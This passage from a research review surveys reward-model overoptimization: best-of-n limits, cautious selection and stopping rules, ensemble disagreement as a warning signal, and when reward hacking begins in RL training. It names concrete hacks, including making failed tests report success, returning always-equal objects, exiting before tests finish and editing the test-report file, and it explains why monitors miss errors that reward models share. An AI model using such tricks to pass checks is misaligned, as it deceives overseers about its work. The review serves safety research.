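The audit doesn't cover *n* above 32, which corresponds to only about 2.5 nats of KL divergence. It also used about 8,000 checked answers for each half of a task's prompts, which is easy with automatic tests but would be expensive with human ratings. The results may also not hold for another language model. Eurus's top-ranked programs were correct 13 percentage points more often than average when Llama 3 8B had written them, but 13 points less often when Claude 3 Haiku had. Whether the other five failing reward models helped or hurt also depended on the language model.

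The input format may also matter. In a separate experiment with 256 answers per mathematics problem, none of four reward models showed a statistically reliable decline when they received both question and answer. When one of them, Tulu 3 8B, received only the answer, formatted as a user's message, accuracy peaked at *n* = 4 and fell by 6 points by *n* = 256. Hiding the question but keeping the normal chat format produced no reliable decline, so the change of format was probably part of the cause.

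### Selection rules that limit the damage

Another approach is to change the selection rule so that extra draws do little harm. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, begin by bounding how far best-of-*n* can fall short of a good comparison model. For rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and a logarithm, the bound is

$$\frac{C}{n} + \varepsilon\sqrt{n}$$

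Here ε is the reward model's typical error on the starting model's outputs, and *C* measures how much more likely the comparison model is than the starting model to produce the comparison model's outputs. The first term shrinks because a larger batch is more likely to contain a good output, while the second grows because best-of-*n* can make an output up to *n* times as likely, including outputs that the reward model badly overrates.

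The two terms balance when *n* is roughly $(C/\varepsilon)^{2/3}$, so halving the typical error raises the suggested *n* by about 60%. This is a worst-case guide, not a forecast for a particular reward model. Huang and colleagues note that it may be impossible to know where the decline begins, especially for an individual prompt.

Their alternative gives each output a weight of

$$\max\left(0, \frac{r - c}{\beta}\right)$$

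where *r* is its proxy reward, β sets the degree of caution, and the cutoff *c* makes the average weight equal to 1. No output can become more than about 1/β times as likely, however many the developer draws. In an experiment on school mathematics problems, best-of-*n* accuracy rose and then fell, while this rule kept its gains as *n* increased. The guarantee is a minimum level of quality, so quality can still slip if it starts above that minimum.

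The developer now has to choose β instead of finding the best *n*. In theory, the best β is about ε/√*C*, but ε and *C* are usually unknown.

Hsu and colleagues set the degree of caution for each prompt from the proxy rewards alone. They scale the rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and assume that the share of outputs within a small distance *u* of the maximum is about $u^{1/\kappa}$. If κ is 1, about 1% of outputs score above 0.99, and if κ is 2, about 10% do. They estimate κ from the highest few rewards using the Hill estimator, a standard formula for measuring tails. This requires no labels, but, as explained earlier, the shape of the scores alone isn't enough to tell whether quality will fall. Gui and colleagues' poor result for score spread also casts doubt on the method, though they measured something different and lacked the data for a direct comparison.

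### Calibrating caution with a hundred comparisons

In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) estimate a reward model's error from 100 ranked pairs. They study simulated robots that, at each step, generate 256 candidate plans close to what a policy trained to imitate demonstrations would do. The reward model, which is trained on preferences, scores the plans, and the robot acts on an average of the plans that gives more weight to those with higher scores.

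Let *w* be a plan's weight relative to equal weighting, so that *w* averages 1, and let *s* be the standard deviation of the weights. Stronger selection means a larger *s*. The gain in proxy reward from selection is the average of (*w* − 1) times the proxy reward. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most *s* times *S*, the standard deviation of the proxy rewards. By the same argument, errors can account for as much as *s* times *E*, the standard deviation of the reward model's errors. The true gain that a planner can guarantee is therefore at most

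$$s\,(S - E)$$

If the errors vary as much as the scores do, even gentle selection cannot guarantee an improvement. Choosing the best of 256 plans gives *s* ≈ 16, and the best score is typically about three standard deviations above average, so a guarantee requires *E* to be less than about a fifth of *S*.

When *E* is smaller than *S*, the safest rule in the worst case uses the same kind of weights as Huang and colleagues' method, with β chosen so that β*s* = *E*. To estimate *E*, someone ranks 100 pairs of the planner's own plans, and the developer counts the share *q* that the reward model orders the same way. The earlier bell-curve formula for a reward model's accuracy converts this share into the correlation between proxy and true reward, $\rho = \sin(\pi(q - \tfrac{1}{2}))$, and *E* is $S\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. Agreement on 75% of pairs gives a correlation of 0.71. Agreement on 50% gives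 zero, so the planner does not select at all. With only 100 pairs, moving the 75% up or down by one standard error gives correlations from about 0.6 to 0.8.

The pairs have to come from the planner's own plans because accuracy on ordinary held-out comparisons was misleading. One reward model agreed with 88% of held-out comparisons, but its scores correlated at only 0.07 with the true reward across the plans. Another, trained on 300 comparisons made by one of the researchers, was 97% accurate on held-out pairs, but strong selection with it did not open a drawer in any of 20 runs. The copied policy alone opened the drawer in all ten runs.

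With 100 pairs ranked by true reward, the calibrated rule succeeded in every run on the drawer task and a plate-sliding task. Its reward was 86% to 94% of the copied policy's, so it prevented failure but did not improve on that starting policy. It also selected too weakly on a task where stronger selection would have helped.

A labeler who shares the reward model's mistakes will make the model look more reliable than it is. When the researcher whose comparisons had trained the reward model also ranked the 100 pairs, the drawer opened in only five of ten runs, compared with all ten when the other researcher ranked them.

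Within each task in these experiments, true reward stayed close to the 2022 formula for best-of-*n*, α*d* − β*d*². Bakshi and Bose prove that the initial slope, α, should be √2 times ρ, with true reward measured in standard deviations. Their prediction came within 6% of the measured slope in 11 of 13 settings. A small labeled sample can therefore give a good estimate of α before optimization begins, but it does not give β, which the developer also needs to locate the turning point.

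### Stopping a training run early

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) derive a stopping rule that uses no true scores during training, only a limit on how much the proxy and true rewards can differ. They study small environments, such as grids, where they can list how often a policy takes each action in each state. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point representing the policy, and each reward function has a direction in which it rises fastest. The difference between the proxy and true rewards is measured by the angle θ between their directions. At 0° the two rewards rank all policies identically.

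At first, training can move the policy straight in the proxy's direction, which also raises the true reward if the angle θ between the proxy's direction and the true reward's is below 90°. Eventually the policy reaches a boundary, because the probability of an action cannot fall below zero, and then it can only move along that boundary. If its path is at an angle φ to the proxy's direction, it may be at an angle of up to φ + θ to the true reward's direction. The true reward can start to fall once that sum exceeds 90°.

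The proxy gain per unit of distance is proportional to cos φ, so the true reward is at risk of falling once this gain drops below sin θ times its maximum. For example, if θ is at most 30°, the developer should stop once the gain is less than half its maximum. This rule gives a warning before the true reward falls, but only one step ahead, and it doesn't predict when the warning will come.

In the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell in 19% of runs without the rule, and in none with it. But the rule reduced the reward by between 10% and 44% on average, depending on the environment. Since most runs would never have declined, much of this loss probably came from false alarms.

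The guarantee also depends on the limit for θ. If the true angle is larger than that limit, the outcome can be as bad as with no rule. Expert judgments could help estimate the angle, but a language model's states would include every possible partial text. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the frequencies from sampled behavior and acknowledge that this may take substantial resources and give noisy estimates.

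### Monitoring the correlation during training

A developer who can obtain true scores throughout a run could instead track their correlation with the proxy scores. If training solves the KL-penalized objective exactly, the average true reward for a given prompt changes with the strength of optimization at a rate equal to the covariance between proxy and true reward among the current model's outputs. The correlation is therefore positive while true reward is rising, zero at the turning point and negative afterward. To forecast the turning point before it arrives, the developer would have to extrapolate a declining correlation to zero.

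In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) propose a monitor of this kind, the Goodhart Divergence Metric, which is the correlation between proxy and true rewards over the latest 128 outputs, or about four training steps in their experiment. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on yes-or-no legal questions with a proxy that rewarded citations, legal jargon and length. Accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50% to 7%, mostly because the answers grew until they hit the length limit and no longer included the required "yes" or "no".

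The metric stayed near zero throughout the run and ended at −0.02, so it gave no warning. The proxy never measured correctness, so there was little agreement with the true reward to lose. A correlation based on 128 outputs also has a standard error of about 0.09, which would hide small changes. The true reward was 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for a missing one, and its average on the test questions fell only from about 0.10 to 0.03 while accuracy collapsed.

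Sahoo and Shenk also calculated a "regret gap", the part of the gain in proxy reward that was not matched by a gain in true reward. They set its scale using the first tenth of training, assuming that the two rewards still moved together then. But accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% at step 15 to 33% at step 45, within the first tenth of the 476 training steps.

They calculated both measures after the run had ended and did not try to extrapolate either one. As they used it, the rolling correlation is at best a way to detect a decline, though it might work better elsewhere, since this was one run with an unusually crude proxy. Checking accuracy on the 84 held-out questions would have revealed the problem in this run within the first 45 steps.

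## Disagreement among reward models as a warning signal

A developer can train several reward models, called an ensemble, on the same comparisons and have each model score every output. The models should agree on outputs that resemble the comparisons, because the training data largely determine those scores. The data do little to constrain scores on unfamiliar outputs, so those scores depend more on accidents of training, such as the random initial parameters and the order of the examples. Researchers hope that disagreement, the spread of the models' scores for one output, will rise as optimization moves beyond the range where the reward models are reliable. A developer could then stop before true quality falls, without collecting new ratings.

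Random differences between training runs affect reward models' scores. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten reward models with the same data and settings, and the ten gave widely varying scores to one ordinary answer about who created Superman. They modeled each score as the true reward plus random noise that averages zero, and simulated a choice among three options with this kind of noise. Relying on the scores gave a worse result than choosing at random in 39% of trials, compared with 0.15% when uncertain scores were trusted less.

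Disagreement works best as a warning in this case, because the spread of the scores shows how large the errors are. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) explicitly makes a similar assumption, that some function of the measured uncertainty limits the reward's error. Neither assumption allows for a large error that all the models share.

### What averaging leaves behind

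Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out what happens when reward models share errors. They treat each model's error on an output as the sum of a shared part and an individual part. Averaging the models' scores shrinks the individual parts, because they partly cancel, but not the shared part. Disagreement among the models reflects only the individual parts, since adding the same amount to every score doesn't change their spread.

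Let every model's error have variance σ², and let the errors of any two models have correlation ρ. If disagreement is the variance of the *J* scores, then

$$\text{error variance of the average} = \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\rho\right)$$

$$\text{expected disagreement} = \sigma^2\,\frac{J-1}{J}\,(1-\rho)$$

For five models with an error variance of 1, this gives:

| Correlation of errors | Disagreement | Error variance of the average |
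|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.92 |

The two quantities always add up to σ², so if the models' individual errors stay the same size, lower disagreement means a less accurate average. A developer who took low disagreement as a sign of safety would feel safest at a correlation of 0.9, where averaging five models is hardly better than using one. Training more models wouldn't help much, because the error variance of the average could never fall below 0.9σ².

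Disagreement among reward models can warn of overoptimization only if the part of each model's error that the others don't share grows as outputs become unfamiliar. Suppose optimization raises each model's error variance from 1 to 3 and the correlation between the models' errors from 0.5 to 0.9. Disagreement among five models, measured as the variance across their scores, then falls from 0.40 to 0.24, while the error variance of their average score rises from 0.60 to 2.76.

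Disagreement can also be harmless. Because scores have no natural zero, one reward model may score every answer to a prompt two points higher than another does. This offset adds to the disagreement but does not change which answer scores highest.

Afrin and Shihab also limit how far the average score can overstate the quality of the best-of-*n* winner. Leaving out the offsets, and assuming that the errors have tails no heavier than a bell curve's, the expected overstatement is at most

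$$\sqrt{2v\log n}$$

where *v* is the error variance of the average. With the five models above and 1,000 draws, the limit is about 1.7 when errors are independent and 3.6 when their correlation is 0.9. The formula limits the gap between score and quality, but it does not give a turning point.

### Why scores alone cannot reveal a shared error

Afrin and Shihab prove that no calculation using only reward models' scores can recover the error the models share. Each score is the true quality *q* of an output plus the model's error *e*. For any function *h* of the outputs that averages zero, the scores would be the same if true quality were *q* + *h* and every model's error were *e* − *h*, because *h* cancels. Any calculation that uses only the scores therefore gives the same result in both cases, although the shared error differs by *h*.

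For example, let *h* be positive for long answers and negative for short ones. Long answers may be better, or length may add no value and every reward model may overrate it. A developer cannot distinguish these cases by comparing the reward models, however many there are. The developer needs either an assumption about the errors or information from outside the ensemble, such as human ratings or an exact check.

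Outside information can also mislead. If a developer measures reward models' errors against a single stronger judge, the judge's own noise enters every model's measured error and looks exactly like an error the models share. Afrin and Shihab propose using two judges whose errors are independent. They multiply the errors measured against one judge by those measured against the other, then average the products, which removes the judges' noise. This worked in simulations, where the judges' errors were independent by construction. The two real judges they tried agreed moderately on school mathematics problems (rank correlation 0.42) but tended to disagree on open-ended prompts (−0.21), so at least one of them was a poor guide to quality on those prompts.

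Afrin and Shihab also ran a small audit with five reward models and 320 school mathematics problems, with 32 answers to each. On the 120 test problems, choosing answers by their average score across all five models gave a correct answer 10% of the time, about 3 percentage points more often than using a single model did on average. None of the more elaborate ways of combining scores was reliably better than the plain average at finding correct answers.

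The audit is weak evidence about strong optimization because best-of-32 is only weak optimization. The language model also got only 3% of its answers right, and 59% of the problems had no correct answer among the 32. Afrin and Shihab hoped to use a small calibration sample to certify a limit on the ensemble's error, but the certificate was uninformative in every setting. With 80 pairs of answers, the allowance for sampling error was about 0.61, while the estimated error variance was typically 0.017. They calculate that a useful certificate would take about 100,000 pairs.

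### How much error models share

A group of models with correlated errors is worth fewer independent models than its size suggests. With equal error variances, the effective number is

$$\frac{J}{1 + (J-1)\rho}$$

In a separate test, Afrin and Shihab found that four reward models built on three families of language models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the same formula to nine language models from seven developers, all released in 2024 or 2025. The models judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority choice of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine votes were worth 2.18 independent ones. Adding more models at that correlation would never raise the total above about 2.6.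 On RewardBench, a benchmark in which judges pick the better of two answers, the nine votes were worth 1.99 independent ones.

Using models from different developers barely reduced the correlation between their errors, which was about 0.44 within a developer's models and 0.39 across developers. Each of the three most strongly correlated pairs combined models from different developers. Asking the models to reason in writing before answering made their errors slightly more alike.

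Some of these shared errors may come from ambiguous sentences on which people also disagree. But even on the 179 items where at least 80% of people gave the same answer, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.67 independent votes.

The majority vote was wrong more often when the models disagreed (37% of items) than when they were unanimous (9%), so a developer could use disagreement to decide which items to check first. But Kohli estimates that nine independent judges would be wrong only about 0.02% of the time when unanimous, so agreement among the real models deserved far less confidence than agreement among nine independent judges would. The test also used fixed sentences, whereas optimization would search for outputs that all nine models overrate.

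### How closely disagreement tracks error

In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) ran an early test of whether ensembles of reward models disagree most where their predictions are furthest from the truth. They started each ensemble from a single pretrained language model, gave every member a new random final layer, and fine-tuned the members on different samples of comparisons between summaries. As a stand-in for the truth, they used the predictions of another reward model that they had trained on the full set of human comparisons.

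Disagreement among ensemble members was only weakly related to error. The rank correlation between the two was about 0.25 with three members and 0.36 with 42, and even the higher figure explains only about 13% of the variation. Labeling the comparisons on which the members disagreed most was no better than labeling random ones. The ensemble's average predictions were still well calibrated. When they gave a summary an 80% chance of winning, it won about 80% of the time. An ensemble's probabilities can therefore match its overall error rate without showing which scores are wrong.

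Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model. This fits the algebra, since adding members makes the estimate of their individual errors more precise but gives no information about the error they share.

Disagreement may be more informative when it is extreme. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained two reward models with different random seeds on labels from a gold reward model. For ordinary outputs, the correlation between the pair's uncertainty and the gold reward was −0.05. The researchers then trained a language model to write outputs that the first reward model scored above average and the second scored very low. For those outputs, the correlation was −0.70, so higher uncertainty usually meant a lower gold reward.

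The language model behind the second figure was rewarded for causing disagreement, so the figure does not show that ordinary optimization would produce a clear warning. Ordinary optimization rewards only high scores and may produce outputs that both reward models overrate. It is also unclear which measure of uncertainty the reported correlations use. The paper first defines uncertainty as the spread of the two scores, then uses the same symbol for the first score minus λ times the second, with λ between 8 and 12. If the correlations use the later definition, the second score dominates the measure, and −0.70 mostly means that the second reward model and the gold model agreed about which outputs were bad.

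The search uncovered real flaws. One leading reward model gave high scores to answers that just repeated the prompt, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and a third to answers without punctuation. People confirmed that the reward model had preferred the worse answer in 79% to 100% of the pairs that the search produced, depending on the reward model. When the researchers simply optimized too far against the same reward models, the share was 18% to 24%. The other reward models rarely shared a flaw found in one of them, so these were mostly errors that disagreement can detect. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss outputs that every reward model overrates.

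Ensembles are only one way to estimate a reward model's uncertainty. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares common methods by accuracy and calibration, and finds that the size and initialization of the reward model matter most. Good calibration on a fixed set of comparisons would not show that uncertainty rises early enough during optimization to warn of overoptimization.

### Optimizing against several reward models

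In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used disagreement to change the reward itself. They repeated the 2022 experiments of Gao and colleagues with open models. The gold reward model had 7 billion parameters, the language model had 1.4 billion, and most of the proxies had 44 million. Each ensemble had five reward models trained on the same comparisons with different random seeds. The researchers ran the experiments once with exact labels and once with a quarter of the labels flipped, to roughly imitate disagreement among human raters.

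They compared three ways to combine the five scores. The first is the plain average. The second, worst-case scoring, uses the lowest score, so the result is high only if all five are high. The third, uncertainty-weighted scoring, subtracts a multiple λ of the variance from the average. The following example uses invented scores and λ = 0.5.

| | Five scores | Average | Worst case | Uncertainty-weighted |
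|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 1, 1, 1, 1, 6 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Answer B | 1.8 from every model | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

A wins on the average because one model scored it highly, but B wins under the two cautious rules. If a shared error had raised every model's score for A by three points, A's result under each rule would also be three points higher, and A would win under all three.

The researchers ran best-of-*n* with up to 12,500 samples, a KL divergence of about 8.4 nats. With exact labels, gold reward did not decline under any of the three rules, and it ended about 30% higher than the average for single reward models. With noisy labels, the gain was as much as 75%, but the plain-average rule led to overoptimization, while the two cautious rules did not.

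Overoptimization was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, the cautious rules reduced it but did not eliminate it. Adding a small penalty of 0.01 prevented it with both exact and noisy labels and did not noticeably lower the gold reward. With noisy labels, a single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2 and ended with a much lower gold reward. Ensembles of four or five models worked better than ensembles of three, with little difference between four and five.

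These results may be too favorable to ensembles. Coste and colleagues flipped labels at random, which doesn't push all the reward models toward the same mistake. Human raters can have consistent biases, such as the preference for longer summaries in OpenAI's 2020 work, and every model trained on their choices can learn those biases.

*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports that an ensemble whose members share everything except their final layers works as well as an ensemble of separate models, with less memory and training time. But members that share so much are likely to make the same errors, so their agreement is weaker evidence that a score is right.

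### Different pretraining and the flaws that remained

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested whether ensembles of reward models work better when their members begin to differ earlier in training. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which also determined the sample of text used to train each one. They then fine-tuned each model five times, producing 25 reward models for every size and task. This let them compare ensembles whose members differed in pretraining with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning. To keep scores comparable, they also trained the preference-based reward models to keep the sum of the two scores in each pair close to zero, which limits the harmless offsets described earlier.

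The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out data, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. They disagreed more about the outputs that optimization selected. In one test, a 3-billion-parameter reward model picked the best of *n* Reddit summaries, and other reward models of the same size scored its picks.

| *n* | Score from the model that picked | Score from models with the same pretraining | Score from models with different pretraining |
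|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 1.78 | 1.66 | 1.51 |
| 16 | 2.45 | 2.26 | 2.02 |
| 64 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 2.35 |

Reward models with the same pretraining showed about 89% of the apparent gain, and those with different pretraining showed about 76%. Comparing only models that shared pretraining would therefore have missed some of the error.

The gap between the first and last columns widens from 0.27 at *n* = 4 to 0.53 at *n* = 64, but the confirmed share stays at 76% throughout, as it would with the bell-curve noise described earlier. The widening gap is therefore no evidence that the summaries had become unfamiliar to the reward models. With the two smaller sizes of reward model, though, the confirmed share falls by two or three percentage points between *n* = 2 and *n* = 64.

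Ensembles selected better summaries than a single reward model did, and those whose members differed in pretraining did best. Each method picked one summary out of 64, and a larger reward model, serving as the gold model, compared it with an ordinary summary. The selected summary scored higher 85.3% of the time with a single 3-billion-parameter reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and 90.0% with one whose members differed in pretraining.

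Reinforcement learning optimized further and produced clear declines in gold reward. The gold rewards below are for a dialogue assistant trained against the smallest reward models, and the ensembles use plain averaging. A weaker KL penalty allows more optimization.

| KL penalty | Single reward model | Different fine-tuning only | Different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
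| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

The ensemble with different pretraining reached a higher peak gold reward at a weaker penalty, but its gold reward still fell when the penalty was weakened further. For larger reward models with different pretraining, gold reward did not decline in this way, but the gold model had been trained on the same comparisons as the proxies. When the researchers used a separate language model to judge the outputs, they found more reward hacking than the gold model's scores had indicated.

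Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for changes in the outputs that all five members of a pretraining ensemble rewarded. They found these shared flaws:

- The dialogue assistant overused lists. They appeared in about half of its answers, compared with about 8% of the answers in the human comparisons.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied much longer passages from the original posts.
- News summaries trained for factual consistency became short and vague, and left out numbers. A summary that says little has few chances to be wrong.

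The human comparisons showed only a slight preference for longer summaries and for copying, but optimization greatly amplified both. This was probably extremal failure in all the reward models at once. They learned the same rule, such as "prefer longer summaries", so their agreement is no evidence that the rule holds for much longer summaries.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) reaches the same conclusion mathematically. As an ensemble grows, optimizing against it approaches optimizing against its members' shared average reward. If that average is biased, adding members makes the result converge on the biased reward instead of the gold one.

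Models from different developers can also fail together. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a language model on mathematics problems, using the average judgment of four language models from different families as the reward. Accuracy improved at first and then fell, while the reward kept rising. One of the four judges was the model being trained, which may have made the reward easier to exploit, but the other three stayed fixed.

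### Whether disagreement rises in time

An ensemble can steer training away from bad outputs without indicating how much further the developer can safely go, so it can prevent a decline without forecasting one. Bukharin and colleagues took another approach to prevention, adding about 1,000 of their flawed outputs to a reward model's training data as rejected answers. Training against the improved reward model could continue for up to three times as many steps before reward hacking appeared, but the developer would still need a forecast of the new turning point.

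Penalizing disagreement during training may make it less useful as a warning. In Coste and colleagues' reinforcement-learning runs with noisy labels, the variance of the five reward models' scores grew about 2.5-fold when the reward was their plain average, but only by about 20% when the reward included a penalty for variance. A small rise under the penalty could mean that the outputs are still good, or that optimization has found errors that all the models share, which the penalty doesn't discourage. A developer could keep a few reward models out of the training reward and use them only for monitoring, though these would still miss any errors they shared with the others.

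The crucial measurement for a forecast is the lead time between a rise in disagreement and the fall in gold reward, and none of these experiments reports it. Coste and colleagues come closest, because they tracked both the variance within the ensemble and the gold reward during reinforcement learning. With exact labels and plain averaging, the variance nearly tripled over the run. But they plot the two separately and do not say whether the variance had risen noticeably by the time the gold reward peaked.

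A fixed variance threshold could fail because, in their experiments, variance started much higher with noisy labels than with exact ones. A threshold chosen on clean data might trigger a warning at the first step of a noisy run, and one chosen on noisy data might never trigger one in a clean run.

Eisenstein and colleagues trained models to summarize Reddit posts for 20,000 steps. Every 2,000 steps, they sampled five summaries for each post and measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. Agreement fell during training, especially with a weak KL penalty and between reward models with different pretraining. But they report the gold reward only for the final model of each run, so we can't tell from their results whether agreement or the gold reward changed first. Agreement might also have fallen just because the five summaries became more alike during training and so harder to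 rank.

To test this signal properly, researchers would choose an alarm threshold on one set of runs and apply it unchanged to new ones, including some in which gold reward never declines. They would then record how many steps passed between each alarm and the peak in gold reward, and how often the alarm went off in the runs without a decline. They could do this with experiments like those of Coste and colleagues, where a gold reward model scores outputs automatically, so additional runs need no human ratings.

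## Abrupt exploits and attempts to predict when they begin

The fitted curves describe a gradual decline in average quality, but reward hacking in programming tasks is often abrupt. The model finds one trick, such as making failed tests report success, and the share of outputs using it can rise from almost none to most within about a hundred training steps. Until then, the trick barely affects the average, so developers have no early change to fit a curve to. Researchers therefore try to predict the onset of hacking, which is the training step at which the share of outputs using the trick passes a stated threshold.

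### How a rare trick spreads

Most of the experiments below use GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm in which the model writes a group of outputs, often 16, for each prompt. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each output's reward, divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and makes outputs with positive results more likely.

Training cannot reward a trick that the model has never produced. Suppose the trick appears in one output out of 10,000, and each training step covers 16 prompts with 16 outputs each. The trick first appears after about 40 steps on average, but about one run in eight will produce it within five steps, and one in thirteen will still not have produced it after 100. The exploit can therefore begin at very different times in runs with identical settings. With 64 outputs per prompt, the average wait drops to about 10 steps.

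When the trick appears, the update can strongly favor it. If an output that uses the trick is the only one of 16 to earn the reward, its value after the subtraction and division is √15, or about 3.9. If half of the group earns the reward, each successful output gets only 1. The update therefore favors a trick most on problems that the model can rarely solve honestly.

After that, growth reinforces itself, because a more common trick appears in more groups. Suppose each step multiplies the trick's odds by 1.1. Going from one output in 10,000 to half of all outputs takes about 97 steps. The trick stays below 1% for the first 48 steps and rises from 10% to 50% in the last 23. Starting at a rate ten times higher would make the onset only 24 steps earlier. Real growth is less regular, but the example shows how a run can look healthy for a long time and then change quickly.

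### Sudden changes in earlier agents

In 2022, researchers documented abrupt failures in agents trained on flawed proxy rewards in simulated traffic control, pandemic policy, blood-sugar management and an Atari game. They made the agents more capable by enlarging the models, training them longer, giving them finer control over their actions or reducing the noise in their observations. More capable agents often earned more proxy reward but less true reward. In some cases, the agents' behavior changed qualitatively at a certain level of capability, and the true reward dropped sharply.

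In one traffic task, the proxy was the average speed of all cars and the true goal was a short average commute. Smaller models merged the car they controlled onto a highway. Larger models stopped the car before it merged, which kept the other cars moving fast but left that car stuck. A developer who extrapolated from the smaller models would have expected the larger ones to merge too.

The researchers proposed anomaly detection as a safeguard and tested several simple detectors that compared an unknown agent's actions with those of a trusted one. No detector was best on every task. This approach doesn't require anyone to identify the exploit beforehand, but it can only detect a change in behavior after it has happened.

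### Six shortcuts with known starting points

It is hard to establish when hacking begins if nobody knows which flaw the model is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solved this by adding known flaws to the reward. They trained a 4-billion-parameter language model to follow instructions or answer health questions. One AI judge scored each answer against written criteria, and this score served as the gold reward. A second judge checked only for one shortcut and added a bonus of 0.5 whenever it found that shortcut. The shortcuts were particular words, warm closing phrases, self-praise and a fixed layout. Each of the eight main runs combined one task with one shortcut.

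The researchers defined onset as the point when two measurements were both at or above their thresholds: the average gap between proxy and gold reward, and the share of top-scoring answers that contained the shortcut. They smoothed both measurements over five steps, then tried three thresholds for the gap (0.08, 0.10 and 0.12) and four for the share (15%, 20%, 25% and 30%). They took the most common of the 12 resulting dates as the onset and reported the earliest and latest as a range.

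Hacking occurred in six of the eight runs. The odds ratio in the last column measures how strongly the shortcut was associated with good answers early in training.

| Task | Shortcut | Onset (step) | Range | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health questions | Warm closing phrases | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| Health questions | Particular words | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
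| Instructions | Fixed layout | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| Health questions | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

The latest onset came seven times as late as the earliest, even though the runs used the same language model, algorithm and bonus. The definition of onset hardly mattered for the self-praise runs, but the fixed layout spread so gradually that changing the thresholds moved its onset by up to 142 steps. A forecast for that run would mean little without a precise definition of onset.

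Wang and colleagues explain the timing by how often the shortcut accompanies real success. If good answers tend to contain the shortcut, training that rewards good answers will also make the shortcut more common. If the shortcut tends to appear in poor answers, the gold reward discourages it. They measured this association over the first 60 steps, before any of the onsets, using an odds ratio, which is the odds that a successful answer contains the shortcut divided by the same odds for an unsuccessful answer. If 10% of successful answers and 5% of unsuccessful ones contain it, the ratio is about 2.1.

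Within each task, shortcuts with lower odds ratios always had later onsets, but each task had only three runs. The pattern is weaker across tasks. The layout shortcut and the health-related word shortcut had similar ratios, 0.86 and 0.91, but their onsets were 210 steps apart.

Wang and colleagues also say that the pattern holds for other bonus sizes, but their own results do not support this. When they repeated those two runs with a bonus of 0.3, the word shortcut had the lower odds ratio (0.79 against 0.88) and should have started later, but it started at step 133 and the layout shortcut at step 316. With a bonus of 1.0, the word shortcut again had the lower odds ratio (0.87 against 0.95) but started earlier (step 70 against step 262).

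The odds ratio also doesn't measure how common the shortcut is. A shortcut in 10% of successful answers and 5% of unsuccessful ones has almost the same ratio as one in 0.1% and 0.05%, but the model produces the first a hundred times as often. Wang and colleagues attribute the lack of hacking in two runs to the rarity of the shortcuts, which were warm closing phrases in instruction-following answers in one run and a fixed layout in health answers in the other. They suspect longer training would have led to hacking there too.

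Shortcuts that were harder to produce seemed to spread more slowly after their onset. In five of the six runs, the shortcut's frequency rose by at least 40% over the next 100 steps. The exception was the layout, which took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% whatever the size of the bonus. When the researchers asked the original model for each pattern, it produced the words every time, the warm phrases 99% of the time and the self-praise 95% of the time, but the layout only 66% of the time. A developer could run that check before training, but only for a shortcut someone had already thought of. The odds ratio has the same limit, because counting a shortcut in early outputs requires knowing what to look for.

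### Testing what the model has learned about its evaluator

A model may learn how to fool its evaluator before it regularly does so. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) tested whether this knowledge, which they call PRIME after the title's initials, gives an early warning. Their main experiment trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model on competition problems, with an incomplete set of tests as the proxy reward and a complete set as the gold reward. The test program had three known flaws. A submission could return an object that compares as equal to any expected answer, end the program before the tests finished, or alter the file that controls how the tests report their results.

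The probe uses a fixed collection of solutions that pass the incomplete tests and fail the complete ones. At intervals during training, the researchers showed these solutions to the current version of the model, called a checkpoint, and asked three questions about each:

- Does this solution really solve the problem?
- Would a limited evaluator accept it?
- Is there a specific mechanism by which it could pass despite failing the task?

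Two other AI models graded each reply from 0 to 5. The probe score is the share of solutions for which all three replies scored at least 4. The solutions stay the same throughout training, so a change in the score reflects a change in the model.

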